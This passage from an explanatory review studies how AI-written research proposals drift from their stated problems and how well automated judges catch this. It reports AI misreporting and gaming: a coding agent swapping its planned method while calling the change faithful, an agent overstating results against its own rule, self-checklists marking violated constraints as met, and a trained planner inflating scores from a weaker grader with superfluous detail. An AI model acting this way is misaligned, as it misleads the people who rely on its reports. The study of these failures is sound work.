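DriftBench's results are partly consistent with this picture, because Flash-Lite's adherence dropped once and then stayed about level while complexity kept rising. A stable level may still be unacceptable, since a proposal that loses its target population in the second turn and never changes again also has stable drift.

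Longer conversations also give reason for doubt. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested models on constraints taken from real conversations. The models followed even a single constraint less accurately as the conversation went on, with drops of more than 11%. With several constraints at once, accuracy fell by more than 40%.

### When the brief is no longer there

In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025), four models revised ideas, code and mathematical solutions over 12 turns, with only their own previous output and a short instruction as input each time. This is an extreme version of what people sometimes do when they paste only their latest draft into a new conversation.

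When asked to make a research idea more novel, Claude Sonnet 4 ended up far from its original idea, at a distance of 0.73, where 0 means the same meaning. Llama 3.1 8B moved only 0.38, partly because it had begun to repeat itself. Feasibility declined over the turns. When asked to make the idea more practical, Claude reached nearly perfect feasibility scores by the eighth turn.

These distances are measured from the model's first idea, not from the problem, so a large distance could in principle mean that the idea had come to fit the problem better. The results for code are clearer. In the runs where later turns asked for faster code, Claude's programs passed their tests 90% of the time on the first turn, but pass rates for the stronger models often fell to almost zero by the fourth. The models were revising the code without the original task, so they could only infer its purpose.

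Handing a draft to a better model may not repair it. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managing a simulated hedge fund mostly kept to their goal of maximizing profit, even under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted from that goal, they often continued the drift.

### Whether the user has changed the task

A user who asks for a more novel proposal may want a different one, and in ordinary conversation a later request usually overrides an earlier one. Some of what DriftBench records as drift may therefore be the model following the user's latest request.

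The objection is convincing for complexity, because the user asks for an extra component and the judge then penalizes the proposal for having one. It is also somewhat convincing for a fidelity score of 3, since a new sample or a wider scope may be what makes a study more novel.

It is much weaker for hard constraints. None of the requests mentions relaxing one, and the model is instructed to refuse changes that would violate them. The director of the New York office could likewise ask for a more innovative plan without agreeing to leave out offline residents. A model that thinks a constraint must be relaxed can say so and let the user decide. In the runs where Kruthof looked for this, the model openly renegotiated the constraint in its final message in only 2 of 282 departures.

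GPT-5.4's results also suggest that a model can respond to the requests and keep to the brief. Its fidelity score stayed at 4.00 while its proposals gained about one component each. But DriftBench doesn't score novelty, so GPT-5.4 may have kept to the brief partly by making its proposals less novel than the user wanted.

Chen and colleagues tested conversations in which a user suggests a change and then rejects it, leaving the original request clear and unchanged. In one example, a customer orders four bags, suggests two, and then decides to stay with four. Accuracy across such conversations was 8.1 percentage points lower than when nobody had suggested a change. Two harmless questions about the same requirement lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so roughly half of the loss came from the extra conversation and the rest from the rejected idea. The new errors often contained the rejected value.

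Models also make mistakes when the user really has changed the task. Too much deference to the latest message can't explain these errors, because the latest request is the one to follow. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with simulated users who added details, revised them and switched to related tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on grade-school math problems was 80.5%, compared with 99.0% when it received the final problem directly.

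## What carrying out proposals reveals

Some mismatches become obvious only when somebody tries to carry out a proposal and finds, for example, that a dataset lacks the information the plan needs. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out proposals written by either a language model or a human expert.

### A randomized trial of research ideas

Each proposal described a new way of prompting language models and included a problem statement, a method and a step-by-step experiment plan. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of them, and human experts had written the other 19. All were written for an earlier study in which other experts scored the ideas from the written proposals alone.

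Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random proposal from one of them, without learning who or what had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and code. The table compares their average scores, from 1 to 10, with the scores the same ideas had received as proposals.

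| Measure | AI ideas, before → after | Change | Human ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, by margins that chance would rarely produce (p-values from 0.001 to 0.025). They also ended up lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could easily be due to chance.

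An AI idea's effectiveness score on paper barely predicted its score after the idea was carried out. The correlation was 0.17, though a sample of 24 ideas is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

### What the researchers had to change

The researchers had to keep each proposal's method but could change details of the experiment if they recorded the changes. Si and colleagues dropped another project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method. The remaining proposals needed about three changes each, whether a person or a language model wrote them, but the kinds of changes differed between the two groups.

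| Type of change | In 19 human ideas | In 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 11 | 18 |
| Measures of success | 5 | 13 |
| Human evaluation replaced by automatic scoring | 0 | 6 |
| Models tested | 10 | 12 |
| Prompt wording | 13 | 7 |

These counts include changes that only added a second dataset or a newer model, so they are not counts of mismatches. But several of the examples that Si and colleagues print are clear mismatches.

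One AI idea, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting," included planned experiments on a collection of film subtitles and a set of sentence pairs in many languages. Neither dataset had the sociolinguistic labels the experiments required, so the researcher removed both. This is much like the New York proposal's use of social media. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that the researcher said does not exist.

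The example closest to objective drift is "Adversarial Stereotype Dissolution Prompting," a proposal to reduce bias that used factual accuracy as its main measure of success. The project could have succeeded by that measure while leaving the model as biased as before. The researcher made the rate of detected bias the main measure instead.

The researchers repaired these faults before anyone reviewed the results, so the faults can't explain why the scores fell. To count mismatches, Si and colleagues would have had to compare each original proposal with its problem statement, and they didn't do that.

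Carrying out a proposal can also introduce a mismatch. The role-play idea originally had native speakers and cultural experts judge the model's answers, and reviewers of the written proposal liked that plan. To save time and money, the researcher used an LLM judge instead. A reviewer of the finished project then found it "hard to gauge whether the outputs really improve in terms of cultural adaptability."

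All six such replacements were in AI ideas. If replacements were unrelated to who wrote the idea, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The proposed evaluations suited their problems but weren't feasible in the three months available, and Si and colleagues conclude that humans were better at planning feasible experiments. Leaving out these six ideas barely changed the results. Effectiveness still fell by 1.92 points for the remaining AI ideas.

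### Why a fall in score is not evidence of drift

A finished project's effectiveness score depends on whether its method beat established alternatives, so a project can address the right problem and still score low. One reviewer gave "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it was hardly better than simply prompting a model to be empathetic, but the project was still about empathy. A project that had drifted to an easier problem might have scored higher.

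Reviewers of the written proposals had no results, so they had to guess how the experiments would turn out. One called an idea worthy of any conference, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough." Part of the fall in the language-model ideas' scores therefore comes from reviewers seeing actual results instead of assuming good ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers had to guess about the human ideas too, and those scores hardly changed.

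Finished experiments revealed weaknesses that reviewers had missed in the written proposals. Most concerned either a lack of rigor, such as missing comparisons with existing methods or too little analysis, or heavy computing requirements. One reviewer objected that a project on bias didn't use the same metrics as other work. This makes its results hard to compare, but it doesn't mean the metrics measure the wrong thing.

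Reviewers also rated how faithfully each paper followed its original outline, and AI and human ideas scored almost the same, at 6.42 and 6.48. These ratings don't measure whether the outline addressed its stated problem, so a researcher who perfectly followed an outline that had already drifted would still get a perfect score.

Whether a result counts as objective drift depends on what the proposal promised, as one human idea shows. Machine unlearning is the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. The proposal was to place other models around the original one to intercept questions on forbidden topics and deflect them. In one test, accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell from 49.5% to 24.6%, about what guessing among four choices would achieve. The original model still had the knowledge, so anyone with direct access to it could get the answers. The paper's title promises only to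 "mimic" unlearning. If it had promised to remove the knowledge, the same system with the same results would have been objective drift.

### How an agent replaced its own method

Si and colleagues prohibited changes to the method, and human researchers mostly complied. AI agents that carry out their own plans can follow them less closely. Three of the four attempts that Trehan and Chopra describe failed. Their project on tree search, in which a planner explores the possible consequences of its actions, shows how an agent can abandon a plan through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

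Such planners usually assume a predictable world. The proposal was to train one together with a simulation of an unpredictable environment, so that the simulation would be most accurate where the planner needed it. Researchers whom Trehan and Chopra consulted warned that this would take a lot of computing. The AI planning stage still recommended it, even though computing was limited to six hours on one graphics processor.

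Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then carried out the plan:

1. It wrote a planner that could handle only one situation at a time, but a training program that sent it many at once. This caused errors and multiplied the amount of computation.
2. When the program ran into the time limits of the cloud service, Claude Code treated the delay as a fault in the method and did not look for a way around the limits.
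3. It replaced the tree search with an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Its log described this as preserving the project's "core" idea of training the parts together.

An evaluation agent, a separate AI system that checked the results, noticed the change. It objected that the program's name still referred to tree search, which the program no longer used. But it called the change pragmatic and technically sound, and asked only that the final report document it.

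Whether this counts as objective drift depends on which goal matters. The simpler system kept some joint training and might still have helped an agent act safely in an unpredictable world, but it was no longer a test of the original idea.

In the project on learning from another AI model's representation of images, the planned method stayed in the code, but one command stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the system that was supposed to learn from it. The program also supplied zeros in place of real rewards, and the standard system that the method was supposed to improve on performed 95% below published results. The method was disconnected by accident, but a reader who looked only for the planned components would have found them all.

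The fourth project did change its question, but openly. Its original aim was to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, by measuring how inconsistent the model's answers were. The detector missed between 85% and 98% of jailbreaks. An AI agent handling revisions then proposed studying why the method fails. The resulting paper doesn't offer a working detector, but it reports the failure in its abstract, so readers won't think the problem is solved. Agents4Science, a conference for research by AI systems, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 submissions.

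### How often the work departs from the plan

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports mismatch rates for several coding agents that planned and ran their own studies. A mismatch is a difference between the finished work and the plan or paper, such as a promised comparison missing from the code. The rate was 17.9% for Claude Code and 33.3% for Moonshot's Kimi Code, which planned more experiments than it could complete. Many such omissions weaken a study without changing its question, so these rates probably overstate how often execution led to objective drift.

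Papers can also describe a method that the code doesn't contain. *ScientistOne* (2026) compared papers from several automated research systems with their code, and the two matched in only 3 of 15 papers from a system called ARC. ARC writes its code and its papers in separate phases with no shared record of the method. The system that *ScientistOne* introduces had one mismatch, in which the paper described a search guided by a language model, but the code used fixed routing rules and never called one. The check isn't perfect, since it penalized another system for submitting ordinary tuning code alongside its solution.

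*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) offers an explanation for why objective drift goes unnoticed throughout a research process. The plan simplifies the objective, and the experiment measures success at the simplified version. Reviewers check whether the write-up is sound, but not whether the evidence bears on the original objective. The bias project would have fit this pattern if its researcher had kept factual accuracy as the main measure, because every later step could have been done competently despite the drift.

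### Later attempts with stronger models

Newer agents have far less trouble with the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, and the papers' authors graded what it produced. The agents completed all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

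The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches much like the authors' own. They then rejected those approaches after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the negative results as findings. An approach that fails on a handful of invented examples might still work on real data, so the evidence didn't answer the question, even though the plan addressed it.

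Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. Caveats disclose a design's weaknesses, but they don't make the experiment more relevant to its question.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Still, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar retreat, in which an agent made only cautious changes after its first bold experiment failed, until people intervened.

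The most recent attempt, reported in Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), went better. GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions about societal problems and completed all five studies on a laptop. Claude Opus 5.5 reran each draft's analysis, reproduced the reported numbers, and found faults mainly in their interpretation.

In one study, an agent tested whether satellite data help match wetlands with similar water conditions. As a control, the agent scrambled the satellite data, and the scrambled data changed the results as much as the real data did. In the draft's abstract, the agent presented the improvement anyway, ignoring a rule it had written in advance for this situation. After the review, the agent changed its conclusion to say that the study had not established an improvement.

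The final papers also state that their measurements don't fully address the problems that motivate them. The wetland study measured agreement with a national inventory's labels, not water in the field, and a study of extreme heat didn't measure any benefit to health. This differs from objective drift because the papers disclose these limits. Still, an agency that wanted to protect wetlands would have most of its work left to do.

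A study of crop diversity shows how hard it can be to fix a data problem. Before the experiments, a second model warned that using one map both to tune and to test the method would hide the map's errors, so the agent switched to farmers' declarations of what they grew. Opus 5.5 later pointed out that the agent was now using those declarations both as the truth and as the audit meant to check it.

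These five successes also came partly from choosing suitable problems. The agent had instructions to discard questions it couldn't check against public data, and four of the five studies used the same kind of satellite data. That is a sensible way to avoid failed data preconditions, but a model working for a client has to address the client's problem, such as the New York office's offline residents, even if another problem has better data.

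*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar pattern in economics, where AI-written research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and by 0.90 in execution. Neither figure measures drift from the stated problem, because a poor idea can still address it.

### Social projects led by people

People have trouble matching projects to problems too. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 26 researchers who build AI systems with charities, hospitals and public agencies. It cites an earlier estimate that 72% of such projects never leave research and development.

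The projects in their own sample did better, with 23 of 38 deployed, presumably because they recruited researchers who had published successful work. Many of the obstacles the researchers described had nothing to do with fit: money ran out, trained staff left, or universities rewarded new papers more than maintaining old software. The 72% is therefore not an estimate of how often proposals miss their problems.

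Some of the obstacles were mismatches, though. One team spent about half a year working out what data its partner had. The partner had said it should have the necessary data, but after several months it realized it had never collected them, so the data precondition was not met.

Another project planned to use AI for wildlife conservation, and a senior official was enthusiastic. But the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns, because the poachers were better armed. A proposal based only on the official's account could easily have addressed the wrong problem.

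One interviewee said that partners sometimes settle on a problem that is technically solvable but not central to the organization's mission. The organization then has little reason to do the work that deployment requires. Statisticians do something similar when they replace a researcher's question with an easier one.

The sample includes an undeployed project that used social media posts to identify substance use among homeless young people. It resembles the New York proposal, but Majumdar and colleagues don't explain why nobody deployed it. Many homeless young people may well use social media, so the data could have been suitable.

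In the interviews, people often discovered these mistakes by visiting the partner and talking to the staff who would use the system. A model that writes a proposal from a short prompt has no opportunity to do either. The interviews can't show whether language models make these mistakes more often than people do, since none of the projects is described as starting from an AI-written proposal.

### Agents working from public-service records

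Giving a model the organization's records might make up for some of this. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four simulated workplaces, including a city budgeting round and a hospital planning its staffing. Each contained records, stakeholders' positions, and unresolved issues such as groups receiving less than a fair share. Ten models, most of them small or fairly old, worked in these simulations with instructions such as "Do what you want."

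The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence that they disregarded anyone's needs, because nobody had asked them for anything. In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to request one.

A more specific prompt asked the agents to look at the files and "see what needs doing." Nine of the models named at least one unresolved issue in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. That looks like the gap between knowing and acting in the experiments on everyday decisions, although an agent that lists what needs doing has arguably done what the prompt asked. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on an issue in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records.

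Agents asked to write a short summary of the files produced something in 86% of runs but opened the main records in only half. A summary by an agent that hasn't read the material is close to objective drift, since it has the right form but can't serve its purpose. However, the prompt asked for a summary of "the files in the directory," which some agents may have taken to mean a description of the folder.

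### AI use in grant applications

Real grant applications would be a better test. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026) summarizes a *PNAS* study in which Yifan Qian and colleagues analyzed proposals that two large universities submitted to the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation between 2021 and 2025. They estimated from the text how much AI had contributed to each proposal.

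Proposals with more AI use were more similar to previously funded work, even among proposals by the same scientist. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with heavy AI use had a funding rate about 4 percentage points higher and about 5% more publications, but few of those became highly cited. There was no such pattern at the National Science Foundation.

None of this measures whether the proposed work suits the stated problem. AI might have made good proposals clearer, or made weak ones seem more conventional and so harder to fault. Publications don't show which happened, because a project can produce papers without solving the problem it was funded to solve. The scientists may also have chosen the problem and method themselves and used AI only for the wording, in which case any mismatch between the two would be their own.

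The collection includes rejected proposals, which outsiders rarely see. Experts could compare the problem and method in each one without knowing how much AI had contributed, then check whether mismatches become more common as AI use increases.

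## How well automated evaluation detects mismatches

Carrying out a proposal, as researchers did in Si and colleagues' trial, is a slow way to learn that it doesn't fit its problem. Software can score a proposal in minutes or less, so people who screen drafts or train models have good reason to use it. Its value depends on the share of mismatched proposals it catches and the share of sound proposals it clears. Both matter because a program that rejects everything would catch every mismatched proposal but clear none of the sound ones.

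### Text similarity

Some of the cheapest methods check whether two texts are about the same thing. RAGAS, a toolkit for testing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, has a relevance score that works backward from the answer:

1. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering.
2. An embedding model turns each of these questions, and the original question, into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
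3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the original question and each generated one, then takes the average.

relevance = [cos(q, q₁) + cos(q, q₂) + … + cos(q, qₙ)] / n

Here q is the original question and q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

Suppose the original question is how the New York office can reach residents of underserved communities, who often have limited access to digital platforms. A model that reads only DeepSeek-V3's solution might write the questions below. The similarities are invented.

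| Generated question | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| How can a city office tailor its outreach to underserved communities? | 0.90 |
| How can the Public Engagement Unit find the best way to contact each group of residents? | 0.88 |
| How can AI predict which engagement strategies will work in a diverse city? | 0.80 |

The relevance score would look excellent at 0.86, but a version of the project that learned from the office's calls and visits would score much the same, because it would lead to much the same questions. The generated questions reflect what a project is for, so the score would miss this mismatch, which is in the data the project depends on.

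Comparing the problem statement with the solution wouldn't help either, because they share so much vocabulary. Both mention the city's diverse population and contain the phrase "especially those in underserved communities." The unsuitable data could even raise the similarity score, since "social media" is close in meaning to "digital platforms."

Similarity is better at detecting a substituted problem. Chen and Zhang's system turned an idea about weighting agents' answers into one about disaster-response drones. The generated questions would have been about drones, so the score would probably have dropped. But a low score shows only that the topic has changed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*: in tests of AI-written paper introductions, keyword-overlap measures agreed only weakly with human judgments of factuality.

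### Overall scores from an LLM judge

An LLM judge can at least read the proposal and reason about it. Emmerson and colleagues had language models score the study's social-good proposals on the same four criteria as the human reviewer, and sampled each evaluation three times. The table shows how closely each judge's average scores tracked the reviewer's, and how much its scores varied between proposals.

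| Judge | Correlation with the human reviewer | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.21 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.036 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.05 | 0.052 |
| The judges combined | 0.02 | 0.024 |
| Human reviewer | | 0.492 |

Even DeepSeek-R1's scores account for less than 5% of the variation in the reviewer's scores (0.21² ≈ 0.044). A judge whose scores vary little can still be useful, because one that only gave scores between 4.1 and 4.3 could rank every proposal correctly. But random fluctuation easily hides real differences that small.

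The judges gave the human-written proposals an average of 4.97 out of 5 for appropriateness, which left almost no room to rate anything higher. The reviewer had scored DeepSeek-V3's proposals 0.62 points below the human ones on average, but the judges scored them 0.01 below. The 0.01 figure may be wrong, because the paper prints identical results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, possibly through a copying error. An error there would make little difference, since no group of AI-written proposals in the judges' table differs from the human ones by more than 0.05 points.

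The judges gave nearly everything the same score, and neither of two limitations explains this. There was only one reviewer, whose own inconsistency could account for part of the disagreement, and the judges were models from 2024 and early 2025.

A system can also get a high overall score while failing at its task. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of AI-written literature surveys in which one system scored 4.42 out of 5 for content. Another model then answered questions on the topic using only the survey's text, and its answers scored 1.97 out of 10. A rival system scored lower for content (4.20) but higher on the questions (3.19).

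A judge might detect mismatches better if asked a narrower question. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu et al., 2025) comes closest to measuring objective drift with a judge. In that study, a language model turned the abstracts of 1,214 machine learning papers into problem statements that gave no hint of the solution, and models then proposed solutions. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rated each solution from 1 to 5 on whether it was feasible and would solve the stated problem. Scores of at least 4 counted as successes, and models succeeded on more than 70% of the problems.

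The share of remaining cases is not a drift rate, because a solution could also fail for being infeasible. The success rate may also be too high. AI critics had rejected earlier drafts and sent them back for revision, so the judge saw only solutions that had passed a language model's review. In some runs, GPT-OSS-120B judged solutions it had written itself.

Mishra and colleagues checked their approach with 20 experts, who compared AI-written solutions with published ones without knowing which was which. In 73.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties, the experts thought the AI-written solution was more likely to solve the stated problem. This is good evidence that the solutions looked relevant, but weaker evidence that the automated judge can detect a solution that doesn't fit the problem, because experts can prefer one solution to another even when neither fits.

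The judge's instructions can greatly affect its verdicts. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish research proposals that experts considered sound from those they considered unsound. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 5.4% of the unsound proposals and all of the sound ones. With an aggressive prompt, it correctly identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 74.4% of the sound ones.

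The second result is a real improvement, since the judge's flag rate rose much more for unsound proposals than for sound ones. The judge would still be hard to use where faults are rare. If 100 of 1,000 proposals were unsound, the aggressive judge would flag about 56 of them and 230 of the 900 sound ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

### Checks against listed constraints

DriftBench, the benchmark in which models revise research proposals under pressure, makes judging easier by giving the judge a list of hard constraints that are meant to be checkable from the text without special expertise.

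To test the judge, Kruthof had human raters check a sample of proposals against the same lists. They found at least one clear violation in 30 of 109 proposals. The judge's scores indicated a violation in only five of those 30, and correctly indicated none in 77 of the other 79.

This judge is usually right when it reports a violation, since five of the seven it reported matched the human labels. Its approval means very little, because 25 of the 102 proposals it cleared (24.5%) had a violation, compared with 27.5% of the whole sample.

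| Judge and task | Faulty proposals caught | Sound proposals cleared | Catch rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, unsound proposals, standard prompt | 5.4% | 100% | 5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unsound proposals, aggressive prompt | 55.6% | 74.4% | 30 points |
| DriftBench judge, violated constraints | 16.7% | 97.5% | 14 points |

Checking the constraints one at a time didn't solve the problem. The raters and a judge both labelled the same 486 checks. The raters found 27 violations and the judge found none, marking 21 of those 27 constraints as satisfied and the other six as stretched.

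One possible reason is that the judge accepted the models' claims about which constraints they had met. Models ended their proposals with a checklist of these claims. The judge saw the checklist, but Kruthof removed it before showing the proposals to the raters. Scoring the same proposals again without the checklist would test this explanation.

The judge's ratings also depend on its prompt. The ordinary Opus judge rated most of the proposals that counted toward the knows-but-violates rate as only stretching a constraint. When told to be skeptical, the judge rated 87% of such proposals, from five of the models, as clearly violating one. Without human labels for all of these proposals, nobody can tell how many of the extra violations are real.

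Software can check some constraints without a language model. Kruthof wrote programs for 104 of the 234 constraints, most of them limits on budgets, durations, sample sizes and the like. Where a proposal gave a usable number, the programs agreed with the judge 96.3% of the time.

Most of that agreement could be due to chance, because both methods rarely found a problem. The programs found one in 0.5% of these checks and the judge in 3.9%. Two checkers that flagged problems at random at those rates would agree about 95.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.16. When mismatches are rare, reports of high agreement between judges and humans should also be checked for chance agreement.

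A program also needs a definite criterion to check. It can compare a budget with a limit, but "the data must represent residents with limited digital access" gives it no number to compare. DeepSeek-V3's problem statement described the residents without stating this requirement, so a checker would have to infer it by working out what conditions each data source depends on.

### Models' checks of their own work

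The checklists at the end of DriftBench proposals did not work as warnings. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a judge rated a constraint as stretched or violated. The model's checklist mentioned the constraint in up to 229 of them. It marked the constraint as met in 223 cases, sometimes with a hedge, and did not flag a problem in any.

The checklists didn't flag any of the 4,052 satisfied constraints either. They passed every constraint, so a reader can't tell from a pass whether a constraint was satisfied.

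The models wrote these checklists as prompted, at the end of the same message as the proposal. A project template that requires a statement of how the solution addresses the problem could easily produce the same kind of text. DeepSeek-V3's proposal already includes a statement that the approach will let the office tailor its outreach so that all residents are informed and engaged. This statement comes right after a list of data that would leave many residents out.

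A separate model can at least check a draft without having just written the argument for it. But in DriftBench's experiment, a second model's warnings about violations clearly helped only one of the four models that received them, so adding a separate checker does not guarantee improvement.

### Rubrics written for one goal

When the criteria are general, such as "thoroughness", the judge has to work out what a particular problem requires. A rubric specific to the goal lists those requirements in advance. Goel and colleagues build such rubrics automatically from published papers, on the theory that a completed study shows what its plan needed to include.

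For each paper, one language model picks out up to three insights and writes a research goal, 15 possible rubric items and a reference solution for each. A second model cuts each rubric to ten items and keeps the best set. In the example about documentation for software tools, half of the ten items restate requirements from the goal, and the rest cover things the goal leaves out, such as exploring a wide range of ways to use a tool.

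Goel and colleagues use the rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. The model sees only the goal and writes eight plans for it. A frozen copy of the same model, which does see the rubric, grades each plan:

reward = rubric items satisfied / total items − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or has the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies seven of ten items scores 0.7 without the penalty and −0.3 with it. Training makes the model more likely to write plans like those that scored above the average of their group of eight. The grader doesn't need to be more capable than the writer, because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one.

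The method appeared to work when 25 machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-30B for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair.

| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Predicted outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without unnecessary steps or complexity | 36.4% |

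The 77.1% is the most encouraging figure here on objective drift, because it concerns whether a plan meets its goal. But it comes from comparing two plans, and the better one can still fail to meet the goal. The experts' average overall scores rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

The plans also became more complicated. Adding a component can satisfy another rubric item, but removing an unnecessary one does not directly raise the score. The word limit caps a plan's length but not the number of things it proposes to do. One of the seven general guidelines requires plans to be efficient in cost and effort, but the grader applied it poorly. Its efficiency scores rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that took no part in the training, fell.

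The overall scores eventually diverged in a similar way. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps Claude's stopped rising with them. Late in training, the plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues avoided the worst of this by using the model from step 100. A model trained for longer could keep earning higher scores from its grader while its plans served the goal no better, and the evaluation itself would then have caused objective drift.

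In a separate experiment with a smaller model, training raised the share of rubric items that the model's plans satisfied from 12.0% to 29.7% when the grader had the specific items, and to 20.9% when it had only the general guidelines. Some advantage for the specific items was expected, because the test used the same kind of rubric.

Automated grading was much less reliable for individual plans. The majority vote of three of the strongest models of 2025 agreed with the experts' majority on the same plans at a kappa of 0.297. If both groups preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, they would agree on about 70% of pairs, compared with 58% by chance. Averaged over hundreds of plans, such votes can show which of two models is better, but they aren't reliable enough for an office evaluating a single proposal.

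How well a rubric detects mismatches also depends on its source. A rubric based on the project that predicted which New York tenants were at risk of harassment might require the use of past outreach records. It would flag DeepSeek-V3's reliance on social media only if it also ruled out data that miss offline residents. It could also lead an evaluator to reject a good plan to survey residents at home, just because the original team hadn't done that.

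### Criteria and evidence from the literature

*IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also derives criteria from published papers, but it doesn't give the model a goal. The model receives five to seven earlier papers and has to find a gap in them worth addressing. Only the grader sees the criteria, and uses them to check whether the model found the gap that a later paper addressed and whether its method makes sense given the earlier work.

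Training Qwen3-8B on these criteria raised the share it satisfied from 10.9% to 24.6% on papers it hadn't trained on. Letting the trained model retrieve passages from the full text of the earlier papers raised the share only to 25.6%. Yet a GPT-5.4 judge chose proposals written with retrieval over those written without it 76.8% of the time.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues read 100 pairs of proposals to find out why. Retrieval had added experimental settings, comparisons and method details, but had rarely changed the gap a proposal addressed. So the judge's overall preference was mostly for a fuller account of the same direction. If that direction was wrong, the extra detail made the proposal more persuasive but no more useful. A criterion about the problem is therefore a more trustworthy way to detect objective drift than a general preference for one proposal over another.

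Under these criteria, a proposal would lose points for finding a different gap from the published one, even though the same earlier papers could lead to several good ideas. This weakness matters less when a client supplies the problem.

*ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) checks each part of a proposal against published papers. It lists the proposed methods, searches for papers that used something similar, and reports what supports or contradicts each method. It also compares the idea with earlier work to see what is new, and suggests improvements.

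The test used 117 research ideas and 1,076 points that expert reviewers made about them, such as an objection that a brain-imaging study lacked a neutral comparison condition. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the system's feedback covered each point. The best version averaged 2.77, compared with 2.33 for the strongest rival system and 2.18 for the same model without the literature search.

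This is progress, but 2.77 is still below the middle of the scale, so the feedback often missed or only touched on the reviewers' points. The measure also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a system could score well by raising every conceivable objection, even if most of them were bad.

A literature search could help with the New York proposal if it found research on who is missing from social media data. But many studies have analyzed social media posts successfully, so a system that searches for the method could report strong support for it without checking whether it suits people who are mostly offline. Zhang and colleagues criticize a more extreme case, a benchmark that uses citation counts for related papers to estimate whether each step of an idea is feasible. Citations can show that a method is influential, but not that it applies to the problem.

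They also warn more generally that a judge that agrees with experts about one property of a text may not agree with them about another. No one has tested these systems' judges specifically on proposals whose data conflict with their own problem statements.

### Judging which proposal experts would prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested more broadly whether models agree with experts about which research proposals are better. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only judgments they held with strong confidence.

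The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would do so 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, a model needs about 56 right answers before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and Claude Fable 5 had about 55.

The models may have been capable of better answers. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used very little text for reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might have changed the researchers' answers too.

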